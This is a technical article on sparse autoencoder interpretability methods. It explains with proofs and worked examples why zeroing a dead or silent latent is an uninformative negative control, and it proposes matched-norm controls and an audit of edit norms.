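# Why ablating a dead sparse autoencoder latent is a vacuous negative control

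## Latents, ablation and what a negative control is for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers hope that it stands for something a person can name, such as a city or a security flaw in code. The text on which a latent fires suggests what it stands for, but does not show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use zero-ablation, which means setting the latent to zero, running the rest of the model on the result and measuring how the output changes.

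The experiment needs a comparison because the output may change due to what the researchers removed, or merely because they disturbed the model. Zeroing a latent that never fires is an obvious but vacuous control. Many SAEs have plenty of these latents, and zeroing one reliably shows no effect, but anyone could predict that result without running the experiment because the latent's activation is already zero.

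### The SAE and its error term

A transformer language model is a stack of blocks. At each token position it passes a vector from one block to the next, and this vector is the residual stream activation. Write $h$ for its value at one layer and one position. The SAE's encoder computes from $h$ a number $z_j$ for every latent $j$, the latent's activation, and the list of these numbers is the code $z$:

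$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat h$ from the code:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The vector $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) explain that the activation measures how much of a latent is needed for a given input, and the decoder direction determines what the latent contributes.

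Training moves $\hat h$ towards $h$ while keeping most of the code at zero, using either a penalty on the activations or a hard limit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses a hard limit called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest. The resulting codes are very sparse. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines public SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, in which 16 of 32,768 latents fire at each position. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes SAEs of up to 33.5 million latents trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which, on average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a given token.

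$z_j$ is never negative under either rule. ReLU guarantees this, but TopK alone does not, so Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their code, though they note that the $k$ largest entries are almost always positive. Zero is therefore the lowest value a latent can take, and a latent at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

The length of $d_j$ is a convention, since doubling $d_j$ and halving $z_j$ leaves the sum unchanged. Templeton and colleagues rescale every decoder direction to length one and multiply its activation by the original length. The rest of this report uses that convention, so $z_j$ is the length of the vector that latent $j$ contributes.

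No SAE reproduces its input perfectly. The reconstruction error is whatever it misses, $e = h - \hat h$, so that by definition

$$h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + e$$

The error term $e$ can be large, and it affects the model's predictions. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so $e$ could account for up to 35%. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE, which omit $e$, its language modelling loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a linear and a nonlinear part, and reports that both contribute to the rise in loss, roughly in proportion to their size.

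### Zero-ablation with the error kept

How a researcher handles $e$ decides what an ablation actually does to the model. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) spells out the usual steps, following an earlier procedure by Marks and colleagues. Encode $h$ and store the error. Set $z_j$ to zero and leave the other latents alone. Decode the altered code, add the stored error back, and run the later layers on the result. Decoding the altered code gives $\hat h - z_j d_j$, so the activation that reaches the later layers is

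$$h' = (\hat h - z_j d_j) + e = h - z_j d_j$$

Everything cancels except the contribution of latent $j$, so researchers can skip the decoding and subtract that contribution from $h$ directly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this for whole sets of latents at once. An intervention's edit is the vector it adds to the activation. Here the edit is $-z_j d_j$, and its length, the edit norm, is $z_j$.

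Suppose an activation $h$ has norm 100 and a latent with a unit decoder direction fires at 15. Zeroing the latent changes $h$ by a vector of norm 15, which is 15% of the norm of $h$.

If the researcher forgets to add the error back, the edit becomes $-15\,d_j - e$. One of the Pythia-70M SAEs in Li's comparison leaves 12.5% of the variance unexplained. An SAE of that quality would give $e$ a norm of about 35 in the example (the square root of 0.125, times 100, if the mean activation is negligible). The accidental part of the edit would be more than twice as long as the intended part, and any change in the output might be due more to the SAE's general inaccuracy than to latent $j$. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which works with image models, avoids decoding the altered code for the same reason.

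*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the reconstruction error out of both runs, comparing the model running on $\hat h$ with the model running on $\hat h - z_j d_j$. These runs also differ by exactly the contribution of latent $j$. But the baseline is then a somewhat degraded model, and because the later layers are nonlinear, they may respond to the ablation differently than they would in the unaltered model. Keeping the error makes the unaltered model the baseline, which seems the better default when the claim is about how the model itself behaves.

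Ablation also "has no strength to tune", which *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) gives as its reason for using it. The model's activation at the edited position sets the norm of the edit, and a fair comparison has to use the same norm.

### Dead, silent and live latents

Some latents stop firing during training, and how many do so depends on how the SAE is trained. We call a latent dead if it has not fired over the last 10 million tokens, the threshold used by both Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. Of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest (1 million latents) had about 2% dead latents, the middle one (4 million) had 35% and the largest had 65%. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% in their SAE with 16 million latents.

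A latent that has not fired in a sample of tokens may still be able to fire, but the sample size limits how often it is likely to do so. If a latent fires on each token with probability $p$, independently, the chance of seeing no firing in $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $\exp(-pn)$. That chance drops to 5% when $pn$ reaches about 3, so zero firings in $n$ tokens give a 95% upper bound of $3/n$ on the firing rate. For 10 million tokens, the bound is 3 in 10 million. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without a single complication.

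A latent at that bound would fire about 300 times in a billion tokens, so it is not strictly dead, but its expected number of firings in an experiment on 10,000 tokens is only 0.003. The bound is a little optimistic because tokens from the same document are not independent, and a latent that responds to one rare kind of text may have had few chances to fire. The 95% figure applies to a single latent chosen in advance. Among millions of latents, some with higher rates will also not fire in the sample. The bound also does not apply to text unlike the sample, so a researcher who plans to use a supposedly dead latent on unusual prompts should check that it stays at zero on them.

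Deadness describes a latent's activity across a large sample of text, but what matters for a particular intervention is whether the latent fires at the positions where the researcher intervenes. A latent is live if it fires there, and silent if it fires elsewhere in the corpus but not there. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It may well be live in a prompt about visiting San Francisco, but in a prompt about tax law it probably stays at zero throughout and is therefore silent.

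At any given position, most latents in any dictionary are dead or silent. If 16 of 32,768 latents fire, a latent drawn at random has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being active there. For the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, the chance is below 1 in 100,000. Some researchers use random latents as controls. *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, compares its chosen latents with an equal number of random ones. The number of latents alone is a poor guide to how such a control affects the model, because the effect also depends heavily on how the latents are drawn.

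### What a control has to rule out

Suppose that the latent that fires at 15 does so on text about France. The prompt is "The city of Paris is located in the country of", and the model is about to answer "France". A researcher zeroes the latent, and the probability of "France" falls sharply. This could be because the model was using the latent's content to answer. But zeroing the latent also moved the activation by 15% of its length, to a value unlike those the later layers usually process, and any other disturbance of that size might have had the same effect.

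Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that zeroing a latent leaves every other component untouched, so any downstream change is due to the latent's own contribution. This is correct, and subtracting $15\,d_j$ did cause the drop, but subtracting a different direction might have caused it too. Liu and Deng themselves add a comparison with other latents at matched norm.

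Ablating a live latent normally has some downstream effect. Li zeroed each latent that fired at 512 positions, without selecting for importance, and the set of latents that fired in the next layer's SAE changed in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of TopK SAEs. Many of these changes may disappear before the output and leave the model's answer the same. Still, showing only that something changed is weak evidence that one latent in particular matters.

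The comparison missing here is what epidemiologists call a negative control. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, popularised the term in their field, borrowing the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate the definition as two conditions. A negative control for an exposure must not itself cause the outcome, and it must share the exposure's bias structure, meaning the other routes by which an association could arise. For example, a study of air pollution and deaths can use the pollution level on the day after the deaths. That pollution cannot have caused the deaths, but it occurs in much the same season and weather. If it is still associated with the deaths, something other than pollution is contributing to the association.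 Bots and colleagues state explicitly that a variable that fails the second condition cannot serve as a negative control in this sense, even if it certainly has no effect on the outcome.

An ablation is an experiment, so confounding by season or weather is not the problem, but the control must still have the same side effects as the treatment. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) illustrate this with coffee in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*. To learn what caffeine does to blood pressure, one could compare coffee drinkers with people who sit quietly and drink nothing. But the difference would also include the effects of everything else in the coffee, such as the fluid, which can raise blood pressure in some people by itself. Decaffeinated coffee is a useful control because it contains everything but the caffeine, and so may well have those other effects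 too.

A control group that receives no intervention can also be useful. Hunter and colleagues describe a brain stimulation study in which one group received a current, one wore the electrodes without a current, and one received no intervention. Some people in the last group still changed significantly in how accurately they responded, which indicated that something besides the stimulation was affecting the measurements. A no-intervention group can therefore be used to detect drift, but not to measure the effect of wearing the electrodes.

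For the France latent, a negative control should therefore be an edit of norm 15 at the same position in the same prompt, without the latent's content. The prompt should be the same because Hoang and colleagues found that removing the same latent can have quite different effects on the output in different contexts. Norm is the most obvious side effect to match, but there may be others. Even a control that shows no effect does not rule out bias. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) argue in *Negative controls* that a null association cannot be proved and that negative controls can miss a real bias.

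In an invented example, ablating the latent lowers the probability of "France" from 0.80 to 0.30. If the control edit lowers it only to 0.78, the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the drop well. If the control edit lowers it to 0.35, the ablation provides very little evidence about this latent, whatever text the latent fires on.

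## Why zeroing a dead latent changes nothing

Suppose the researcher picks a dead latent as the control for the France latent and zeroes it at the same position in the same prompt. Zeroing a dead latent amounts to running the unaltered model a second time, so the probability of "France" stays at exactly 0.80. The control would show no drop whatever the France latent does, even though the result looks ideal on a bar chart beside the France latent, whose ablation lowered the probability by 0.50.

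### The proof

With the error kept, zeroing latent $j$ replaces $h$ with $h' = h - z_j d_j$. If $j$ is dead, then $z_j = 0$ and

$$h' = h - 0 \cdot d_j = h$$

The later layers compute the output from this activation and the unchanged activations at other positions. Call that computation $g$. Since $h' = h$, we have $g(h') = g(h)$. Every later activation and every logit (the score the model gives each possible next token) is therefore the same in both runs. Any metric computed from a run's outputs, such as accuracy or the probability of one answer, is also the same, and any distance between the two output distributions is zero.

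Many experiments edit more than one position. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, zero a latent at every position except the first and write the edit as a sum with one term per position. Each term is minus the latent's activation at that position times its decoder direction, so if the latent is zero at every position, the sum is zero. Zeroing a hundred dead latents also changes nothing, and adding a dead latent to a set of live ones doesn't change the effect of zeroing the set.

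The proof assumes only that the latent is zero wherever the researcher edits and that the model computes the same output from the same input. It therefore holds for any model, any prompt, any SAE training method and any direction $d_j$. If the researcher samples answers from the model's output distribution, an edited run and an unedited run can give different answers, but so can two unedited runs.

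### Why the result is not evidence

There are two explanations for the drop from 0.80 to 0.30. Either the model was using the content of the France latent, or any edit of norm 15 would have done similar damage. A useful control result is more probable under one explanation than under the other. Bayes' rule says by how much it should move the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{content} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{damage} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{content})}{P(\text{damage})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{content})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{damage})}$$

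The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Zeroing the dead latent produces no change with probability 1, whether the content matters or generic damage is the cause. The ratio is therefore 1, and the result leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that a control edit which does have norm 15 would have a small effect with probability 0.9 if the content explanation is right and 0.2 if the damage explanation is right. Observing a small effect would then multiply the odds of the content explanation by 4.5, which should move a researcher who began at even odds to about 82%. Dead-latent runs should leave the same researcher at 50%, however many there are, because each run multiplies the odds by 1.

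Ordinary significance tests do not detect this problem. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of both ablations on each prompt and runs a paired test on the differences. Every control effect is exactly zero, so each difference is just the effect of ablating the live latent, and the test statistic is the same as it would be with no control. Even a tiny p-value is evidence only that ablating the live latent has some effect on average, as ablating a live latent normally does.

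Ablating a dead latent meets Bots and colleagues' first condition for a negative control, because it cannot affect the outcome, but it fails their second, because it shares none of the treatment's side effects.

A near-zero effect can still be strong evidence if the edit changed the model's activations. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing one latent made an edit of norm 97, taken over all positions, and moved the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing another made an edit of norm 24 and moved it to 0.403. The larger effect came from an edit about a quarter the size, so edit size explains it poorly. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the fact as an illustration, but the comparison could have gone the other way, whereas zeroing a dead latent can't have an effect because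 it doesn't change the activations.

Some studies exclude dead latents from the start. Liu and Deng define their ablation only on prompts where the latent fires. Hoang and colleagues keep a latent only if it is active in at least eight contexts. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* applies a similar rule to the images on which it tests latents of vision models, and also requires the ablation to have a minimum effect on the output. This minimum is necessary because the method divides by the squared size of that effect, which for a dead latent would mean dividing zero by zero. A bar chart of raw effects involves no division, so a dead latent's zero can be plotted as if it were a measurement.

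### Other ways to ablate the same latent

Researchers sometimes replace a latent's activation with a value other than zero, and some prefer this because a normally active latent may rarely be at zero. The table applies these alternatives to a dead latent. Here $r$ is the latent's mean activation over some reference text, $z_j'$ is its activation on another prompt, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and $m$ is a latent that fills a free place in the TopK selection.

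| Operation | Edit if latent $j$ is live | Edit if latent $j$ is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $-z_j d_j$ | 0 |
| Mean-ablation | $(r - z_j)\,d_j$ | 0 |
| Resample-ablation | $(z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$ | 0 |
| Scaling by $\alpha$ | $(\alpha - 1)\,z_j d_j$ | 0 |
| Masking before TopK | $-z_j d_j + z_m d_m$ | 0 |
| Projecting out $d_j$ | $-(d_j \cdot h)\,d_j$ | $-(d_j \cdot h)\,d_j$ |

Mean-ablation replaces a latent's activation with its average, which Guo and colleagues take over prompts from the same task. A latent that never fires has an average of zero, so the replacement changes nothing. If the latent fired very rarely in the reference text, the change is negligible. For example, a latent that fired on 3 tokens in 10 million, each time at strength 15, would have a mean of 0.0000045, and mean-ablation would move an activation vector of norm 100 by only that much. A silent latent is different,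 because its mean can be well above zero. Resample-ablation takes the replacement from another prompt, where a dead latent's activation is also zero.

Scaling a dead latent also changes nothing. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which edits models that control robots from images and instructions, multiplies latents by a factor $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero ablates the latent, a value between zero and one weakens it, a value above one amplifies it, and a negative value reverses it. The paper points out that none of these settings can switch on an inactive latent, because any multiple of zero is zero. Adding a vector can, and matched-norm injection relies on this.

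In a TopK SAE, a latent can be masked before or after the top $k$ values are selected. Suppose $k$ is 3, the encoder's four highest values at some position are 15, 9, 4 and 3, and the dead latent has a value of 1. Masking the strongest latent after selection leaves 9 and 4. Masking it before selection leaves 9, 4 and 3, because the fourth latent moves into the top three, so the order changes the edit for a live latent. Masking the dead latent leaves 15, 9 and 4 in either order, because it isn't in the top three. If fewer than $k$ values are positive, the dead latent can be selected with a negative value, but the ReLU sets it to zero, as it would any latent that replaced it, since that latent's value would also be zero or less.

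Researchers often estimate ablation effects from gradients instead of running every ablation. The estimate is the edit multiplied by the gradient of the output, so it is also zero for a dead latent, because the edit is zero. But the gradient along $d_j$ need not be zero. *Decodability is Not Causality* ranks latents by how much a small change in their activation would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False", and this ranking has almost no correlation (0.07) with how strongly the latents fire on average. A dead latent could therefore rank high and still have an ablation effect of exactly zero. That zero doesn't show that the model ignores the direction, because the latent contributed nothing along it to remove.

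Projection is the one entry in the table that does something. It removes everything in $h$ that lies along $d_j$, regardless of what the encoder computed:

$$h'' = h - (d_j \cdot h)\,d_j$$

The length of this edit is $|d_j \cdot h|$, which is zero only if $h$ is perpendicular to $d_j$. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the squared components of $h$ along any $n$ perpendicular directions add up to $\|h\|^2$. All directions are equally likely in a random choice, so the average squared component along a random direction is $\|h\|^2/n$, and the typical length is $\|h\|/\sqrt{n}$. The activations of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so $\sqrt{n} = 48$. If $h$ has norm 100, projecting out a random direction makes an edit of norm about 100/48, or 2.1.

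That is a non-zero edit, but it is only about a seventh as long as the France latent's edit of 15, so it would still be a weak control for the size of the disturbance. The length could also be larger or smaller, because a dead latent's direction may not behave like a random one. Some researchers call projection "directional ablation", so when a dead latent is reported as "ablated" with a non-zero effect, it is worth checking whether the operation was projection.

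### When the error term is missing

The output can also change if the researcher forgets to add back the reconstruction error $e$. Decoding the "ablated" code of a dead latent gives $\hat h$, so the later layers receive $\hat h = h - e$ instead of $h$. The edit is then $-e$, which had a norm of about 35 in the earlier example.

This effect would be the same for any dead latent in the dictionary, or if the researcher had encoded and decoded the activation without ablating any latent. If several dead latents have identical non-zero effects, the error term is therefore probably missing.

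Hoang and colleagues leave the error out of both runs, so ablating a dead latent would have no effect in their setup either. Another way to avoid the problem is to decode only the difference between the altered and original codes and add the result to $h$. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* does this and notes that it preserves the part of the activation that the SAE does not model. For a dead latent, the difference between the codes is a vector of zeros.

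If the researcher left out the error in both runs, the dead-latent run has some use because it lets them subtract reconstruction damage from the estimate. Suppose the probability of "France" falls by 0.50 when they zero the live latent and by 0.20 when they zero the dead one. The 0.20 is reconstruction damage. The remaining 0.30 is the difference between running the model on $\hat h - 15\,d_j$ and running it on $\hat h$, the comparison that Hoang and colleagues make on purpose. But the two runs still differ by an edit of norm 15, and the researcher hasn't tested what another edit of that norm would do. "Reconstruction baseline" would also be a clearer name for the dead-latent run, since "ablation" suggests that somebody tested a latent.

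### A check on the software

Zeroing a dead latent is a reasonable test of the code because the correct result is known in advance. If the code subtracts $z_j d_j$ from $h$ directly, the change should be exactly zero. If it decodes the latents and adds the reconstruction error back, rounding can leave a small difference. Researchers often run models in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so decoding and adding the error back could move an activation of norm 100 by a few tenths. In 32-bit arithmetic, the difference should be below a ten-thousandth. It is best to set the tolerance before running the test. It also helps to keep the batch of prompts the same, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch changes.

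A larger difference points to a bug. The code may have omitted the error term, zeroed the wrong latent, or rescaled the activation for the SAE without scaling it back. However, the test also passes when the edit never reaches the model, for example because the researcher attached the intervention to the wrong place or the code returned the original activation by mistake. The researcher therefore also needs to zero a live latent and confirm that the activation moves by $z_j$.

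*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* distinguishes sanity checks from controls well. It tests whether ablating a latent in one SAE has the same effect as ablating its closest match in another, and it checks the procedure on two altered copies of each SAE. One copy reorders the latents and rescales their weights without changing any latent's contribution, so every pair has to match. The other keeps the decoder directions but swaps the encoder weights among latents, so that they fire in different places and the pairs should fail to match, and none did match. The criteria were fixed before any measurement. The paper uses the term "sanity checks" for these runs and "control" only for comparisons whose outcome was open, such as matching latents to an SAE with random decoder directions.

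### "It shows that the method is clean"

If the dead-latent bar is flat, the encoding, the decoding and the surrounding code don't disturb the model. But ablating the France latent also subtracts a vector of norm 15, which might disturb the model whatever the vector represents. Ablating the dead latent subtracts nothing, so it can't test for that disturbance, and a researcher can't use it to show that the intervention itself is harmless.

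Zeroing a dead latent also cannot serve as a no-intervention group of the kind that Hunter and colleagues describe. Such a group was useful in the brain stimulation study because people change between measurements. A model with fixed weights gives the same output for the same prompt, apart from rounding, so there is no drift to detect.

Control ablations that have little or no effect can support a claim about the method when the control latents are live. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares ablating latents tied to a single token with ablating latents that are not. The control ablations left the tested token's rank within a factor of two of its original value in at least 99.96% of cases, and the median rank did not change. The paper concludes that a difference it found between two families of SAEs is not a general artefact of ablating latents.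 That follows if the control latents were firing at the edited positions, because the same procedure then removed something without much changing the token's rank. Ablating dead latents would also have left the rank unchanged, but it would not have supported the conclusion.

The random latents in *Decodability is Not Causality* are a less clear case. Ablating them flipped the model's True/False answer on 1% of statements, compared with up to 27% for latents that mattered both to the model's answer and to a probe (a simple classifier that reads truth from the activations). Ablating dead latents would have flipped no answers, so at least some of the random ones must have fired on some statements. But the 1% could be low because their content was irrelevant to the question or because most of them were at zero most of the time, and the flip rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

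### A precedent from gene editing

Biologists encountered a milder version of this problem with CRISPR, a technique in which a short guide molecule leads the enzyme Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, where it cuts. Researchers use it to disable thousands of genes in a population of cells and see which losses slow their growth. Cutting DNA can itself harm a cell, whichever gene is cut. A common negative control was a non-targeting guide, which matches nothing in the genome, so Cas9 makes no cut.

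In *Genome-scale measurement of off-target activity using Cas9 toxicity in high-throughput screens*, Morgens, Wainberg and colleagues (2017) compared non-targeting guides with "safe-targeting" guides, which cut at sites that have no known function. The safe-targeting guides were more toxic in every growth screen, with p-values below $10^{-26}$. Using them as controls instead of non-targeting guides also reduced the number of genes whose loss was found to slow growth in one human cell line, from about 2,100 to about 1,900 at a false discovery rate of 1%. So roughly 200 of the apparent discoveries depended on a control that left out the damage from cutting. For the same reason, *CRISPRO*, a paper on finding the functional parts of proteins by gene editing, recommends normalising scores to guides that cut at neutral sites.

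The non-targeting guide is still a better control than a dead latent. Cells produce it and load it into Cas9 like any other guide, so it can reveal harm from those steps, though not from cutting. Zeroing a dead latent involves no comparable steps that could affect the model, because the later layers receive the original activation.

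## Checking whether a control ablation did anything

Ablating a live latent is also a vacuous control if the latent is silent on the inputs being tested, because zeroing it subtracts nothing. Researchers who pick control latents at random can easily end up with silent ones.

### How often a random latent is live

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and 64 of them fire at each token. A latent drawn uniformly at random is then live at a given token with probability 64/16,384, or 0.39%. The chance that a set of ten random latents contains at least one live latent is

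$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{64}{16384}\right)^{10} \approx 3.8\%$$

Zeroing such a set at one position changes nothing about 96% of the time. The set would need about 177 latents for an even chance of removing anything.

Real SAEs can be sparser. Guo and colleagues use an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, where an average of 41 fire per token, and one with 131,072 latents on Gemma-2-9B, where 32 fire. The chance that a random set of ten latents includes at least one that fires on a given token is about 2.5% for the smaller model and 0.24% for the larger one.

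The latent under test is usually active because researchers choose prompts on which it fires. In the France experiment, they chose prompts that all activate the France latent, without selecting for whether the control latents fire. The experiment may therefore compare an edit of norm 15 with no edit.

The 3.8% doesn't depend on how evenly the latents fire, because 64 of them are live at the token regardless. Evenness matters when the researcher uses the same control set on many prompts. If all latents fired equally often, a set of ten would include a live latent on about 4 prompts in 100. If the same 64 latents fired on every prompt and the others never did, about 4% of sets would include a live latent on all 100 prompts, and the rest would include one on none.

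Real latents fall between these extremes. Some respond to things found in almost any text, such as punctuation, and others to a single rare topic. On Guo and colleagues' prompts, only 86 of the 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B fired at the final position on at least 10% of prompts. A random set of ten has about a 5% chance of including any of those 86. Ablating most such sets would therefore do very little at that position. Because an occasional set would include a latent that fires often, a researcher who draws only one set learns little about random latents in general.

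A random ablation is more likely to include a live latent when the researcher edits more positions. "The city of Paris is located in the country of" has ten words, which would typically be about ten tokens. If latents fired independently at each token, a random latent would be live somewhere in the prompt 3.8% of the time, and at least one latent in a random set of ten would be live 32% of the time. In a 100-token passage, the figure for the set would be 98%. These are probably overestimates because firings cluster. A latent that responds to legal language may fire on dozens of tokens in a contract and on none in a recipe.

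### Silent at the final position, live elsewhere

Checking only the final position of the prompt, where researchers often read the model's answer, can miss that a control latent fired earlier and wrongly suggest that ablating it did nothing. Guo and colleagues, who edit every position except the first, found 548 latent-task pairs for which the gradient estimate of the ablation's effect, averaged over prompts, was not negligible. In 213 of these pairs (39%), the latent never fired at the final position.

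None of those 213 ablations was vacuous, because an edit that changes nothing has an estimated effect of exactly zero. The latents fired at earlier positions, and later attention layers can carry a change from there to the final position. Zeroing the same latents only at the final position would have changed nothing. Some of the effects may still be tiny, because the threshold for "negligible" was only a thousandth of a standard deviation in the answer's log-probability.

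A control is also vacuous if its edit is non-zero but cannot affect the answer. After its last attention layer, a transformer processes each position separately, so an edit made after that layer at an earlier position cannot affect the prediction at the final one. An edit at a position later in the text than the one where the researcher reads the answer cannot affect it either, because these models pass information only forwards through the text. The researcher should therefore count only edits that can influence the measured output.

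### The audit

The first step is to log the edit norm for every control run, where a run means one control set on one prompt. For a set of latents $S$, the norm over all edited positions $\tau$ is

$$N = \sqrt{\sum_{\tau} \Big\| \sum_{j \in S} z_{\tau j}\, d_j \Big\|^2}$$

where $z_{\tau j}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at position $\tau$. For one latent at one position, this is just its activation. For a set, adding up the activations can mislead, because the directions may overlap or partly cancel. Two latents that fire at 3 and 4 make an edit of norm 5 if their directions are perpendicular and 7 if they are identical. Some SAEs have decoder directions of other lengths, or rescale the model's activations before encoding them, and the calculation then has to include those factors, as Guo and colleagues do.

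The next step is to report the share of control runs with zero edit, and the same share for the latent under test. The safest way to identify these runs is from the latents' activations, because rounding can leave a small difference between the model's activation before and after a zero edit. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* counts a latent as active on a token if its activation there is positive. By that rule, a control run has zero edit if no control latent is active at any edited position.

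The third step is to separate exact zeros from small effects, because only a run in which the ablation changed the activations can be evidence against generic damage. A coarse measure can hide the difference. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* uses a token's rank as the outcome for its control ablations, and the rank can stay the same even when an edit shifts the token's logit. The paper also tabulates the median change in the logit, which is a finer measure.

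The researcher has to check whether a control ablation did anything by looking at the edit, not the effect. Discarding control runs because their effects were small would remove the best evidence against generic damage and inflate the control mean. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* can reasonably require a minimum effect of about a ten-thousandth of the size of the unedited output, because it needs an effect for a second SAE to reproduce, but a negative control doesn't need to have an effect.

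Finally, recompute the control mean without the exact zeros. If a share $s$ of the runs had zero edit, the two means are related by

$$\text{mean over edited runs} = \frac{\text{mean over all runs}}{1 - s}$$

A reader can therefore correct a published average if the paper reports $s$. For ten random latents at one position in the first example, $s$ is about 0.96, so the overall average understates the effect of a live control by a factor of 26.

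In an invented example, a researcher zeroes the France latent on 100 prompts, and the probability of the right answer falls by 0.30 on average. Zeroing a random set on the same prompts lowers it by 0.028, so the France latent seems to matter about eleven times as much as a random set. But according to the log, the edit was zero in 90 of the 100 control runs. In the other ten, the probability fell by 0.28 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

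| Control runs included | Mean drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.028 | 0.010 to 0.046 |
| The 10 with a non-zero edit | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.35 |

When ablating the control set removed something, it did almost as much damage as ablating the France latent. The zeros from the other 90 runs lowered the average and made it look precise, since the interval for all 100 runs is about a quarter as wide as the interval for the ten runs that removed something. The median would be an even worse summary, because it is exactly zero.

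The zeros don't belong in the average, because the researcher wanted to know whether another edit of similar size would have done similar damage, and ablating a silent latent makes no edit. Silent latents are part of the dictionary the researcher sampled from at random, so including them would be right for estimating how much a typical latent contributes to these prompts. But we already know from the SAE's sparsity that nearly all latents contribute nothing at any one position.

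Recomputing the mean helps, but drawing new controls that are live is better. The recomputed mean rests on only ten runs, and latents that fire often are over-represented among them. The researcher should also compare those runs with the France latent's effect on the same ten prompts, since that effect may differ from its average over all 100. The edit norms in the ten runs may also still be well below 15.

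Some researchers divide effects by edit norms to account for differences in edit size. Guo and colleagues did this when they compared sets of up to ten latents chosen by different rules. On GPT-2, zeroing sets chosen with gradients changed the answer's log-probability by an average of 0.467 standard deviations, against 0.013 for sets chosen with regression coefficients. The regression sets also made the smallest edits, which Guo and colleagues say is consistent with those latents rarely firing on the test prompts. After they divided by the root-mean-square edit norm, the gradient sets still had larger effects on all four models.

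This check is useful, but it only partly corrects for zeros. Suppose a set is live on 10% of prompts, with similar edits and effects on each. Including the zeros cuts the mean effect to 10% of its value on live prompts but cuts the root-mean-square norm only to 32%, so the ratio is still about three times too small. Dividing by the mean norm instead would remove the distortion in this case.

### Random controls in recent papers

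Two recent papers use random latents as controls without reporting how often those latents fired. The latents may well have been live, and the researchers may have checked this without writing it down. But without the firing rates, a reader can't tell how much weight the control results deserve.

*Decodability is Not Causality* draws its random latents from those left after it picks the latents under test. In one comparison, zeroing 16 random latents flipped the model's answer on 0.8% of statements, against 12.1% for 16 latents that mattered to both the probe and the model. Zeroing the random sets also hardly moved the probe's reading, and the paper describes the change in the model's output distribution as near zero. The paper reports that the latents under test made up 5.7% of the activation's norm, but gives no figure for the random ones.

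The random sets must have been live on at least the 0.8% of statements where the answer flipped, and the rate at which latents normally fire gives a rough estimate of the actual share. Guo and colleagues list an SAE of the same size, for a nearby layer of the base version of the same model, in which an average of 35 latents fire per token. At that rate, 16 random latents would include a live one at the final position on about 3.4% of statements. If the researchers edited only that position, where they took their activations, the flip rate among live runs would be about 24%, twice that of the latents under test.

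That figure is hard to believe, since a live random set would usually contain only one active latent. It is more likely that the random sets were live more often than the base rate implies, perhaps because some draws included a latent that fires on most prompts. Still, the correct flip rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to much higher, and logging the edit norms would determine it.

Besides the random sets, the paper's main argument rests on another control, which zeroed the 16 latents whose directions were most closely aligned with the probe. This removed 13.9% of the norm, more than twice as much as zeroing the latents under test, but flipped only 6.1% of answers. Both edits changed the activations, so comparing them would show that edit size alone doesn't explain the flips even if zeroing the random sets had changed nothing.

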